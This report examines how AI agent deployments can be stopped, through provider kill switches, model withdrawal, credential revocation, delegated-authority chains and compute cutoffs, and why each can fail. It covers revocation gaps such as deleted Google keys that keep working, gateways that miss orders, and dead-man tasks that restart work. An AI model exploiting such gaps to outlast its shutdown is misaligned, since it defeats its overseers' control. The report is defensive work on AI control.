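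If Control Room itself fails, the engines refuse all research requests. This is sensible for a laboratory, which loses some working time. On a public service, the same design would cut off every customer if the stop control failed. OpenAI has not extended Control Room to its public service, which Raj reports has its own systems for taking down a model. Tracking individual jobs would also be harder there. OpenAI's researchers must register each job, but an outside customer can run any number of agents under one key and open more than one account.

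Two products sold to businesses work at the gateway. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) launched its AI Kill Switch in November as part of Falcon Guardian, a product that monitors the agents in a customer's organisation. CrowdStrike says a security team can terminate an agent where it runs, stop it from restarting and cut off its access to the company network. An authorised person has to give the order.

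So far, CrowdStrike's kill switch can block an agent's access to models through the gateway, but controls on computers, cloud systems, identities, apps and browsers are still in development, according to EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026). CrowdStrike warns that rival tools which watch only the network "go blind" when an agent runs a local or open-weight model, but its own kill switch has much the same weakness until its control on customers' computers is ready.

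MuleSoft, a subsidiary of the software company Salesforce, told Axios that its Agent Kill Switch product lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and that the order "holds, even if the agent tries to evade it". But according to the product's documentation, *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, the switch works only on gateways that the customer runs itself. An administrator must also register each agent, give it an identity in the customer's login system, and apply the kill-switch policy separately to each model proxy, the point through which agents reach a model.

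The policy then compares an agent's identity with the blocked list, character by character. It would not affect an agent that presents a different valid identity or reaches the model through a proxy without the policy. The gateway can flag suspicious behaviour, but a person must review each flag before quarantining an agent. If an agent is cut off by mistake, an administrator can restore its access in seconds.

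Either product could be useful to an employer whose agents are well registered. Neither controls agents that belong to someone else, so stopping a deployment spread over hundreds of businesses this way would require each business to have a suitable gateway, recognise the right agent and use the gateway to stop it. Ariel Parnes, chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga, told Cybernews that "a brake doesn't tell you when to press it" (*CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*). A provider can suspend an account without the customer's help, but it has the same difficulty working out which account to suspend.

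### Malware with a key inside

Some malicious software calls a language model while it runs and has the model write part of the attack. This makes the attack harder to detect, because the harmful code does not exist until the model generates it. It also makes the software brittle, because it needs a credential to call a commercial model, and many authors put an API key in the program.

Researchers at SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, used this weakness to search for such software. They searched a year's worth of files on VirusTotal, a service to which people upload suspicious files, for text with the recognisable structure of a provider's key. They found more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys (talk summarised in Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro, *LABScon25 Replay*).

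Many of the files with keys were probably ordinary programs whose developers had left the keys in by accident, so the researchers also searched for prompts written into the code and used small language models to judge whether the prompts had a harmful purpose. They found previously unknown malware, including MalTerminal, which may be the earliest known program of its kind. The talk also covered LameHug, which researchers attribute to APT28, a hacking group linked to the Russian state.

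The API key is a good target because every copy of the malware can contain the same one. A responder who finds one copy can send the key to the provider. Once the provider disables it, no infected machine that relies on it can get new code or decisions from the model, not even those nobody has found. The malware can still do whatever its author programmed directly, and code the model supplied earlier may keep running. If the attackers can still send instructions to the infected machines, they may be able to send a new key too.

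More than 6,000 keys appeared in about 7,000 files, so most keys were probably in only one or two. Disabling one would therefore seldom stop many different programs, although a single program may run on thousands of machines. Attackers can also release a new version with another key, at little cost if the key is stolen. Revoking a stolen key also interrupts the victim's own software. The research dates from 2025, and malware authors who know of it have good reason to stop storing keys in files. Agents run by a competent operator are less exposed to revocation, because the operator can keep the key on a server and replace it there.

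### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The clearest test of withdrawing a model came in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department issued an order under national security export controls (Kahn, 2026). National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first known use of those powers against a particular frontier model. Anthropic had released both models on June 9 and withdrew them on June 12.

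| Who lost access | Model | When access returned | Time without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users of Anthropic's own services | Fable 5 | July 1 | 19 days |
| Customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft's clouds | Fable 5 | July 1 or later | At least 19 days |
| Selected US organisations | Mythos 5 | Between June 26 and June 30 | 14 to 18 days |
| Other approved partners | Mythos 5 | July 1 or later | At least 19 days |

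Anthropic did not say when Fable 5 would return to the three clouds, only that it would be as soon as possible.

The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. A regional block would not have satisfied it, because a French engineer and an American colleague in the same Chicago office send requests from the same place. Anthropic didn't know enough about its customers to cut off only foreign nationals, so Americans lost access to the models too.

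The interruption also affected software running unattended. Companies had built Claude into internal tools, customer services and agents, and the National Law Review advised them to look for any that still called the two models, including through aliases and automatic routing. Some systems adopt a provider's latest model automatically, so an agent could have moved to Fable 5 in those few days and then stalled without its owner choosing either change.

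Customers could switch to Opus 4.8 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 was a less certain alternative because the government had asked the company to limit it to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The Vercel figures described earlier don't show which models Fable 5's early users chose.

The withdrawal may not have removed the ability that worried the government. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case it produced code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic tested other models on the same tasks, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model in the test could produce the exploit code, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If those results are right, an attacker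 could have done these tasks just as well with another model.

Anthropic was defending its own product. The tests covered only the examples in Amazon's report, so they don't show that the other models matched Fable 5 at harder work. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic describes it as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, so withdrawing it probably removed a capability its users could not replace. But those users were a small group of approved organisations doing defensive work.

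*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the US government lifted the controls on June 30 and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed it had relaxed them. By then Anthropic had trained the new filter for Fable 5. In effect, the filter cut off one feature instead of the whole model. It took more than two weeks to build, a long time in an emergency, but it let hundreds of millions of people use the model again.

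### Limits on outside agents, and outages

A provider can also restrict agents as a class, without accusing any customer of misuse. This is easy when the provider hosts them. Anthropic sets separate rate limits for its Managed Agents service, and Google publishes quotas for its own agent-hosting service, according to Ansari. A harness on a customer's computer is harder to identify, because it sends the same kind of request as any other program. The provider would have to recognise it by a label it attaches, the instructions and tools in its prompts, or the pace of its requests.

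Such a restriction would first affect developers who label their software honestly. Its effect would also depend on what else the provider sells. If a provider barred outside agents from a cheap monthly subscription but still accepted them at the full price per token, operators would pay more but keep access to the model. The higher price could stop a hobbyist or an agent that does low-value work in bulk, but it would have little effect on a well-funded operator and none on a criminal using somebody else's key.

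An outage cuts off every user without warning, so it is a fairer test of fallbacks than a planned retirement. It can also take down all of a provider's models together, whereas Fable 5's users could switch to Opus 4.8 under the same account. But operators expect an outage to end within hours, so those whose agents can wait have little reason to rebuild them around another company's model. The requests that Vercel's gateway completed by switching providers came from ordinary failures of this kind. An outage lasting several days at one of the largest providers would resemble a deliberate cutoff much more closely, because operators would have to decide whether to move and rivals would have to find the capacity to serve them.

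## Revoking credentials

When a model provider suspends an account, its agents can no longer make new decisions, but they may still hold credentials for mail, records and ordering systems. Programs they started earlier can keep using those credentials without a model. The services that issued the credentials can revoke them, thousands at a time if they know which ones. Revocation may take effect in seconds or hours, depending mainly on how each service checks credentials.

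### How a service checks keys and tokens

An API key is usually a long random string with no expiry date. A service cannot tell from the string alone whether it is valid, so it has to look the key up. When the factory's agent searches the maintenance records, the check has four steps:

1. The harness sends the key with the search request.
2. The server that receives the request looks for the key in its copy of the list of valid keys.
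3. If the key is there, the server reads which account it belongs to and what that account may do.
4. The server runs the search or refuses it.

The account holder revokes a key by deleting it from the service's list of valid keys. If the service has only one copy of the list, the next request with that key fails. A large service keeps copies on many servers, and a server with an old copy still accepts the key.

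A signed token contains the holder's identity, the service it is for, the holder's permissions and an expiry time, along with a cryptographic signature from the issuer, such as the factory's login system. The records system checks the signature with the issuer's public key, reads the expiry time and permissions, and decides without contacting the issuer. This is fast and works even when the login system is down. But if the factory disables the agent's account, the token's signature is still valid, so the records system lets the agent in until the token expires.

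When its token expires, the agent needs a new one to continue. It usually gets this by sending the issuer a longer-lived credential called a refresh token, and the issuer can refuse. Disabling an account therefore takes full effect only when the current token expires. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* guide for Azure DevOps, a service for software teams, tokens generally last an hour, so the service may take up to an hour to react when an administrator deletes a user's account.

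If nobody tells the service about the revocation, the worst-case delay is roughly:

delay = remaining life of the token + cache time

Cache time is how long a service relies on an earlier decision to let the agent in without checking the token again. Suppose an agent obtained a one-hour token a minute before the factory disabled its account, and the records system caches decisions for five minutes. The token has 59 minutes left, and a decision cached just before the token expires lasts five minutes more, so the agent could keep its access for up to 64 minutes. A key with no expiry date works until its deletion reaches every server and cache.

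The service could instead check the token with the issuer every time an agent presents it. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) considers the extra network request acceptable in most cases. The service then needs a rule for when it cannot reach the issuer, because letting agents in would also admit those with revoked tokens, and refusing them would stop legitimate work.

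Microsoft's login system, Entra ID, issues tokens and exchanges security events directly with services such as Exchange and Teams, so a service can reject a token before it expires. This feature became generally available in January 2022, according to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026). Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* guide for Entra ID warns that an event may take up to 15 minutes to arrive. Because participating services can learn of a revocation early, Microsoft lets their tokens last 28 hours instead of the normal 60 to 90 minutes, as Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) explains. Longer-lived tokens need fewer renewals, but if an event never arrived, an agent could keep its access for more than a day longer than with a normal token.

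### Google keys that outlive their deletion

In *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, Leon reports on tests by the security company Aikido that measured how long one common kind of key works after deletion. In each of ten trials over two days, the testers created a Google API key with access to Gemini, deleted it, and sent three to five requests a second until several minutes had passed without a valid response. The deleted keys kept working for a median of about 16 minutes, with a range of nearly 8 to nearly 23 minutes.

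The deleted keys stopped working at an uneven rate. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another, apparently because some of Google's servers had registered the deletion and others had not. In five more trials, the testers sent requests from rented machines in the United States, Europe and Asia at the same time. The median success rate was 22% from Asia and about 49% from the United States and Europe.

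At one request a second, a key that keeps working for 23 minutes can serve up to 1,380 more requests (23 × 60). Some servers refuse requests, so the true number would be lower, perhaps 700 if half succeed, but a harness that retries after each refusal loses only a little time. An agent that also waits for a model and its tools might make a request every ten seconds, for a total of 138, which is enough to finish many jobs. A hundred such agents sharing the key could send 13,800. The key can also give access to files and cached conversations that its owner has stored with Gemini, which an attacker could copy in far fewer requests.

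Google can revoke other credentials faster. Aikido found that deleted service account keys, which belong to programs instead of people, stopped working in about 5 seconds, and a newer type of Gemini key stopped working in about a minute. Responders therefore need to know which type of key an agent is using before they can estimate the delay. Even a short delay can matter if the key can create others. Leon cites an earlier finding that Amazon's cloud accepted deleted keys for about four seconds, long enough for an attacker to create new credentials with one.

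Google closed Aikido's report as "won't fix". As Leon understood the reply, Google regards the delay as a known property of the system, not a security problem. That is reasonable for a customer replacing an old key, who loses nothing if it works for another 15 minutes, but it is a poor answer for somebody trying to stop an attack, especially as Google tells users on the deletion screen that a deleted key can no longer make requests. Leon advises users to assume that deletion takes 30 minutes and to watch the key's traffic in the meantime. Even 30 minutes may be too short, because Aikido ran few trials at a modest request rate, and faster requests might reach a server that still accepts the key after that.

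### Shared keys and separate keys

Revoking a shared key stops every agent that holds it, which suits responders when all the holders are unwanted, as with copies of the same malware. In an ordinary company, though, a customer-service agent, a nightly report and the company website may all use the same key. If the agent goes wrong and the company revokes the key, all three lose access. Sometimes a person shares access with an agent. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, notes that services often cannot distinguish an agent's actions from the user's own. Revoking such an agent's access may lock the user out too.

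Companies can reduce this collateral loss by changing how they issue credentials, but each arrangement has its own weakness.

| Arrangement | What one revocation stops | Weakness in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| One key for many agents | Every agent with the key | Legitimate agents stop too |
| One key per agent | One agent | Responders must find every key |
| A key issued by a gateway | The agents that use that key, at that gateway | Every gateway must receive the order |
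| A credential that expires by itself | The next renewal | Legitimate agents stop if the issuer fails |

Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, tested separate identities in a small laboratory. Each agent had its own signed identity, and a gateway revoked any agent that used a planted credential, while the others kept their access. In a separate test on a rented machine, an attacking client logged in to a decoy system and was first refused within 303 milliseconds, although its own token was still valid. This was much faster than Google's deletions, partly because one gateway made all the decisions and had no distant copies to update. The experiment also produced a false alarm when a legitimate agent used the planted credential and lost its access, even though its instructions contained the correct one. If the agents had shared a key, that mistake would have cut off all of them.

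Separate keys help responders less when the operator is hostile. To stop 100 agents with 100 keys, responders must find all the keys or have the issuer trace them to one account, and the operator may be able to obtain or steal more. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends combining a permanent record of each agent's identity with narrow, short-lived permissions. It also recommends separate "suspended" and "retired" states, so that revoking an agent's access does not delete the evidence. In Google's system, by contrast, the traffic graph puts requests made with any deleted key into one group labelled as unknown, so an investigator cannot tell an attacker using a leaked key from an old program that nobody has updated.

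Separate virtual keys at a gateway such as Fastly's let an administrator cut off one agent without replacing the provider's key for the rest. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes designs in which an intermediary also checks what the agent may do and carries out the operation itself. This works well with one gateway, but if there are several, each may keep its own record of who has permission.

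### When a gateway misses the order

*Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) tested what happens when a revocation reaches only some gateways. The researchers set up eight gateways on Amazon's cloud, each storing a record of an agent's permission to use tools. When they ended the agent's session, the login server sent a revocation to two receivers, each of which had to pass it to four gateways. They then blocked the connection between one receiver and its gateways and left everything else running.

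Both receivers stored the revocation and confirmed receipt. The four gateways that got the message refused all 113 calls sent to them, but the other four accepted all 112 of theirs, and each accepted call created a real file or database record. The results were the same in all 30 rounds and in 30 more on a second set of machines. When the researchers restored the connection, the gateways refused every call. About half the calls got through because the experiment isolated half the gateways, so that rate does not indicate how often this happens in practice. The experiment does show that a login server can report a successful delivery while agents keep working.

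Liu and colleagues therefore divide a revocation into six stages:

1. The issuer records the revocation.
2. The issuer puts a message in a queue.
3. The receiver confirms that the message has arrived.
4. The receiver checks and stores it.
5. Every gateway blocks the agent and confirms that it has done so.
6. No further action takes effect at any gateway during a set period.

The researchers count a revocation as complete only if the issuer has recorded it and every gateway has passed the last two stages. In eight test cases, a rule that checked only whether the revocation had been stored wrongly declared success in seven. A rule that waited for every gateway's confirmation was still wrong in five, for example when an action went through before the confirmation arrived. The full rule made no mistakes, though the researchers had written both the rule and the cases. The full rule also covers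 only gateways on a list drawn up beforehand.

A refusal can also change what an agent does next. Liu and colleagues ran an agent on GPT-4.1-mini, now an old model, through ten file and database tasks, twice under each condition, and revoked its access after its first tool call. When all the gateways received the revocation order, the agent made 31 more calls, all of which failed. When the order did not get through, it made 344 more calls and changed files or databases 145 times. The agent passed the checks on only 4 of 60 task runs, and a stronger one would probably try more alternatives after a refusal.

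The researchers also simulated 1,000 gateways to compare ways of spreading revocations when a fifth of the gateways miss the message. Checking with the issuer before every call took about 600 messages per gateway, and a fifth of legitimate use was cut off if gateways refused calls whenever the check failed. Having each gateway read a log of revocations every ten seconds took 6 messages but let through about 51 calls per gateway that should have failed. Sending revocations directly and letting gateways recover missed ones from one another and a log took 8 messages and let through less than one such call per gateway. This looks like the best option, but it exceeded the researchers' message limit when half the gateways missed the message.

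Credentials that expire automatically avoid much of this problem because the revocation does not have to reach the gateways. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens* discusses tokens that last five minutes. Once the issuer stops renewing them, the agent loses access within five minutes plus any cache time, even at gateways that nobody can contact. The issuer has more work, since 1,000 agents need 12,000 renewals an hour with five-minute tokens, compared with 1,000 with one-hour tokens. An issuer outage longer than five minutes also stops every legitimate agent. Such interruptions are harder to avoid on long tasks, which, as South notes, may outlast the token an agent starts with.

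### Authority that the agent has passed on

Revoking an agent's own credential may not revoke the authority it has given to others. The factory's agent might ask a second agent to compare suppliers, schedule a price check for the next morning and put an order in a queue. South warns that agents that create other agents can build long chains of authority with no clear limits on what each agent may do.

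Such a chain can also multiply the delay. Suppose the factory's agent has a five-minute token that lets it issue one to a second agent, which can issue one to a third. If the factory revokes the first agent's access just after its token begins, the second agent could get a new token nearly five minutes later, and the third nearly five minutes after that. The third could keep its access for almost 15 minutes after the revocation. The issuer can prevent this by never letting a token outlast the one it came from.

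Another safeguard is a heartbeat, a signal that an agent sends at regular intervals to show that it is running. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes credentials that work only while the parent agent keeps sending heartbeats. When the parent stops, its child agents lose access within a limited time if the clocks and keys are reliable. This does not cancel orders that a supplier has already accepted.

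Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, propose a stricter test of whether a revocation has finished, which they call root-scoped quiescence. The "root" is the original grant of authority, such as the production manager's permission to order parts. To be quiescent is to be inactive. After the factory withdraws the permission, the root is quiescent only if:

- every system where an action could take effect now refuses new actions that rely on it
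- the systems have accounted for every action they accepted before they began refusing
- all the remaining work under it has ended or now relies on another valid permission

The last condition matters when agents work for more than one person. Suppose the factory's ordering agent serves both the production manager and the maintenance manager, and the factory withdraws only the production manager's permission. Stopping the agent would interrupt maintenance's orders, but letting it continue unchanged might allow an old production order to go through. Under Zhu and Wang's rules, the agent may continue a job only if the maintenance manager's permission alone is sufficient, and the system must record the change.

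Their procedure works as follows:

1. A central ledger retires the permission, so nobody can issue new credentials under it.
2. Each system where actions take effect installs a "fence", a rule that rejects later actions under the retired permission.
3. Each system reports the jobs, schedules and messages that depended on the permission and what became of them.
4. A coordinator matches every message that one system sent with a record of what the other did with it. Otherwise, two systems could each report an empty queue while a message was travelling between them.
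5. A separate program returns one of three verdicts: quiescent, not quiescent or indeterminate. Missing evidence never counts as success, however long the coordinator has waited.

Zhu and Wang tested the procedure on 17 cases. In two, a program acknowledged an order to cancel but still carried out the action. In a third, the ledger had retired the permission, but the system where the action took effect had no fence, and the action went through. With both the ledger and the fence in place, the system rejected the same action in two cases. It also rejected late actions after a restart and from a process that had started before the revocation. All 17 cases ended as the researchers had specified, and a separately written checker rejected all 44 records they deliberately altered.

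The tests ran on local software with harmless records in place of real orders and payments, so they support the logic but don't measure how well outside services would cooperate. If a service offers no way to block an action or find out what happened to it, the verdict is indeterminate. The procedure also needs a complete list of the systems involved. A company might compile one for its own agents, but nobody has one for a deployment spread over hundreds of unrelated operators.

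Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, describes a similar shutdown procedure for laboratories that test powerful agents. The test environment records the programs agents start, the work they delegate, the tasks they schedule and the permissions they use, and the agents cannot change this record. When a test reaches a stopping condition, a controller uses the record to cancel running and waiting tasks, disable schedules and revoke access. It also disables saved instructions and settings that could restart the work.

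The order of these steps can matter. An agent may have left a program that starts a task when it stops receiving a regular signal, so the controller must disable that task before stopping the agent. If the agent runs a service that must continue, a trusted replacement must take over before the agent stops. An independent program then checks for running processes, waiting tasks and remaining access. In an urgent shutdown, Lu wants this check done afterward so that it doesn't cause a delay.

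Lu gives no test results and acknowledges two limits. The controller may have to stop unrelated work as well if the record is incomplete, and it cannot undo changes an agent has already made to another organisation's systems. These limits matter less to a laboratory that controls the whole test environment than to a model provider, which sees a customer's requests to the model but not the jobs the customer's agent has scheduled elsewhere.

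### The Salesloft Drift revocation

In August 2025, several companies revoked a widely used AI chat agent's access because attackers had stolen its credentials. The agent, Drift, is a product of the sales-software company Salesloft. It answers visitors on its customers' websites and connects to systems such as Salesforce, where companies keep sales and customer records. Salesloft held OAuth tokens for those connections. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the attackers got into Salesloft's account on the code-hosting site GitHub, then into Drift's cloud systems, where they took the tokens. The theft hit hundreds of organizations, according to The Hacker News' *Salesloft Takes Drift Offline After OAuth Token Theft Hits Hundreds of Organizations* (2025).

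| Date in 2025 | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 18 August | Attackers | Used the stolen tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce systems |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce | Revoked all active Drift access and refresh tokens for Salesforce |
| By 28 August | Google | Revoked the Drift Email tokens and disconnected Drift from Google Workspace |
| By 31 August | Salesforce | Disconnected Drift from Salesforce, Slack and the marketing tool Pardot, then disconnected Salesloft's other products from Salesforce |
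| 5 September | Salesloft | Took the whole of Drift offline |
| 16 September | Salesloft | Brought Drift back without all of its connections |

The companies' accounts of the first revocation agree. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a Google investigation, reports that Salesloft worked with Salesforce to revoke the tokens on 20 August. Salesloft's undated first notice reports that the company detected the problem and revoked the connections on the same day. Sophos' *Salesloft Drift security incident* (2025) dates Salesloft's advisory to 20 August. Salesloft therefore detected the problem 12 days after the first known theft and decided to revoke the tokens in less than a day. The notices do not give the hour at which the tokens stopped working, so they cannot be used to measure propagation delay.

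Revoking the refresh tokens as well as the access tokens was essential, because the attackers could have used any working refresh tokens to obtain new access tokens. But the revocation came two days after the last known theft from Salesforce, so it mainly prevented further copying. The attackers had also searched the stolen data for passwords and for keys to Amazon's cloud and the data service Snowflake. Cancelling Drift's tokens did not disable those credentials, so their owners had to find and revoke them one by one. Workday, a business-software company whose data the attackers had reached, disconnected Drift, invalidated its tokens and urged its own customers to replace any credentials they had shared in support requests.

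The initial response also missed other connections. On 9 August, attackers had used Drift Email tokens to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Larsen and colleagues confirmed this on 28 August, eight days after the Salesforce revocation. Sophos reports that Salesloft acknowledged on 27 August that all Drift connections could be affected.

How quickly the remaining credentials could be revoked depended on who managed them. Salesloft cut off hundreds of customers' OAuth connections in one operation by replacing the centrally managed client keys, which it says invalidated all the affected tokens. Some customers had instead connected Drift to other services with their own API keys. Salesloft could not revoke these, so it asked each of those customers to do so inside the other service.

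Customers lost legitimate service as a result. After 20 August, they had to reconnect Drift to Salesforce by hand, and from 5 to 16 September the chat agent was missing from their websites. The cutoff also affected Salesloft's main sales platform, although Salesloft said there was no sign of malicious activity there. While Salesforce kept that platform disconnected, sales staff could not import Salesforce records, log their activity in Salesforce automatically or use the platform's forecasting tools. They could still make calls, send emails and load contacts from a file. Before restoring each connection, Salesloft had to help the customer reconcile records that had changed separately in the two systems.

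Salesloft's other AI agents, which research potential customers and personalise emails, kept working throughout the Salesforce disconnection. They used data Salesloft had copied before the cutoff, along with newer information from the web and from Salesloft itself. Only the agent that summarises deals depended entirely on the last copy from Salesforce. It kept running too, but its information grew older every day.

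## Withdrawing compute

Salesloft's other agents kept working without Salesforce partly because nobody had taken away the machines they ran on. A supplier can also withdraw those machines. Almost any computer can run a harness, but an operator who hosts a model also needs machines with AI chips, which cost much more and are sometimes impossible to get.

### Machines for the harness and machines for the model

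A harness does little computing of its own, so it can run on a laptop or a small rented server. If a cloud company shuts down the server, the operator can install the same software on another company's server. The agent can then resume from its last recorded step if the operator kept the log elsewhere.

AI chips are harder to replace. In November 2025, an intruder in a company's Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud account tried five times to start a machine with a recent type of Nvidia chip, but AWS had no capacity. The intruder settled for an older type of machine with eight A100 chips, which cost $32.77 an hour, or about $23,600 a month, according to *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026), a report from the security company Sysdig.

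A compute cutoff therefore mainly hurts the deployments that run their own model. In the earlier example of 1,000 deployments, 850 relied on provider A and 150 ran their own model at a quality of 0.6. Suppose 100 of those 150 rent their AI chips and the other 50 own them. If every compute provider stopped serving the 100, the population would lose 60 of its 940 points, or about 6%. The 850 would lose nothing, because their model runs on A's machines.

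The same cutoff has a much larger effect after model providers have acted. In the example, after A and B both withdrew service, 500 deployments set up their own model and recovered 300 points. Most real operators would have to rent the chips to do this. If compute providers turned away 400 of the 500, the recovery would shrink to 60 points and the total would reach 150 instead of 390. Compute providers can therefore help most by refusing new customers during the days when operators are looking for a replacement.

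### What a cloud company can do and see

A cloud company controls its machines completely, and it can act at several levels:

- It can suspend the account, which stops everything the customer runs there, including legitimate work.
- It can stop a particular instance, as cloud companies call a rented machine. An operator who still has a working account can start another.
- It can isolate an instance from the network. The programs on it keep running, but the agent cannot reach an outside model, its tools or its operator, and investigators can still examine the machine.
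- It can reduce the computing power available to the customer while it investigates.

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) assessed how compute providers could help regulators. They rated action against an account "highly feasible", since providers already do it routinely. They found that providers could not act against a particular model without looking at customers' code or data, but thought that further technical work might change this. A provider therefore cannot simply cut off everyone who runs a certain model.

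To identify the customer, the provider has several kinds of information, which Heim and colleagues sorted by how easily a customer could falsify them.

| Information | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, billing address, payment card, internet address | Yes | Much of it |
| Type of machine and hours rented | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
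| How busy each AI chip is | Sometimes | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code and data | No, by design | Already hidden |

The billing records are reliable, but they show only that somebody rented AI chips. Heim and colleagues wanted to detect the training of the most powerful models, which in 2024 took tens of thousands of chips running at a fairly constant rate, with little outside traffic. A customer who runs a model for a few hundred agents may use one machine or a few dozen, and the load would look much like that of a company with a popular chatbot. The harness machines would stand out even less. A provider would usually need an outside tip, such as a complaint from a victim who had traced an attack to one of the provider's addresses.

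Unlike their customers, providers can compare accounts. AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign* describes an operation that began on 2 November 2025, in which intruders used stolen credentials to mine cryptocurrency on customers' machines. AWS engineers found it when they noticed the same techniques in several customers' accounts. The intruders had miners running within 10 minutes of getting in. They set up groups that could each grow from 20 to 999 machines, and turned on a safeguard against accidental deletion, which victims had to turn off before they could remove the machines.

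AWS treats activity inside an account as the customer's responsibility, so it alerted the customers and left the clean-up to them. Each victim had to decide separately whether to stop the machines. Mining is also easier to recognise than an agent deployment. The mining software connected to known mining sites, which AWS's monitoring checks for, whereas a machine running a model may exchange data only with its operator's agents.

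### The Sysdig intrusion

Brucato and Clark describe an intruder who got into an AWS account on 28 November 2025 with credentials that the victim had left in publicly readable storage. Within eight minutes the intruder had obtained an administrator's keys. The speed, the style of the code and some invented details, such as a link to a code repository that doesn't exist, suggest that a language model carried out much of the attack. The intruder used 19 identities, so revoking one or two would not have ended the intrusion. Some of the activity was LLMjacking, in which the intruder used stolen access to run models that AWS resells, but the intruder also wanted AI chips.

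A cloud key lets its holder give orders to the cloud company, such as "start a machine" or "delete this file". The machine has its own ways of logging in, separate from the key. One of the intruder's scripts prepared a machine with AI chips and started a program on it that would accept connections directly from the internet. According to Brucato and Clark, the intruder could have used that program to return to the machine even after the victim had revoked every AWS credential.

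Revoking the keys would have prevented the intruder from starting more machines, but an existing machine would have kept running, at the victim's expense, until somebody stopped it or cut its network connection. Responders therefore need to list everything created with a stolen key and check for other ways the intruder could regain access. The same intruder had written, but not deployed, a function that would issue new credentials for AWS's models to anyone who visited a web address.

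The evidence does not show a machine running after its key stopped working, because the intruder shut down the A100 machine after five minutes, for unknown reasons. Brucato and Clark could not tell whether the intruder planned to train a model or resell the computing power. They recommend that organisations set a rule across all their AWS accounts that forbids starting unapproved types of machine, which would have stopped this part of the attack. A company that never uses AI chips loses nothing by blocking them, and neither an intruder nor one of the company's own agents can then start a machine that has them unless the rule changes.

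### Checking who rents the chips

To refuse new customers, a provider needs some idea of who they are. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government make compute providers verify their largest customers, as banks must. Its main argument is that a government cannot recall an exported chip or control how the buyer uses it, whereas a provider that rents out the same chip can shut off access at any time and knows how much each customer uses.

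Under Egan and Heim's scheme, the provider would check a company's registration, its directors and anyone who controls it or owns at least a quarter of it. It would ask what the computing power was for, watch for use that didn't fit the answer, and report customers who matched a high-risk profile set by the government. Egan and Heim also considered that the customer might be an AI agent, such as a model that behaves like a computer worm and seeks more machines to copy itself onto. A provider could refuse such a model because it isn't a legitimate legal entity.

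Egan and Heim designed the scheme for companies that train frontier models, though, and expressly left out inference. They proposed a threshold equal to the computing used to train a model such as GPT-4, at an estimated cost of $50 million. A month on the A100 machine in the Sysdig case costs roughly one two-thousandth of that, so a self-hosted agent deployment could run for years without reaching the threshold. A threshold low enough to cover it would also cover many ordinary businesses, and they warn that collecting too much information would make the information useless.

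Any threshold gives customers a reason to divide their orders. Bank customers did this when American banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day. Egan and Heim want compute providers to share information to spot one customer buying from several of them, but they note that US antitrust law may restrict this. If a dispersed deployment has many unrelated operators, its orders are already divided among them, and sharing information would not reveal a single customer because there isn't one.

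Heim and colleagues extended the proposal from checking customers to enforcing rules. Providers would keep records, verify what customers claimed about their work, and restrict or end service to those who broke the rules. They would also disable certain systems, including an AI that spreads like a worm. Heim and colleagues warned that customers could move to countries with weaker rules, so the scheme depends on wide international adoption.

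An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 called for US cloud providers to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. The Commerce Department proposed rules for the identity checks in early 2024, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Congress has since focused on chips. In early December 2026, its leaders agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The bills would restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and require checks on where exported chips go.

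Identity checks at sign-up would also not have stopped the intruders in the two AWS cases, because they took over existing accounts of genuine customers. A provider can catch this only by monitoring how accounts are used, for example by noticing when a company that has never used AI chips suddenly asks for the largest machine on offer.

### Chips that need permission to run

An operator that owns its chips has no compute provider that could suspend its account. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (January 2024), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed controlling such chips through the hardware. Each data-centre AI chip would contain a security module that stops the chip from working unless it has a valid operating licence, a digital key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically.

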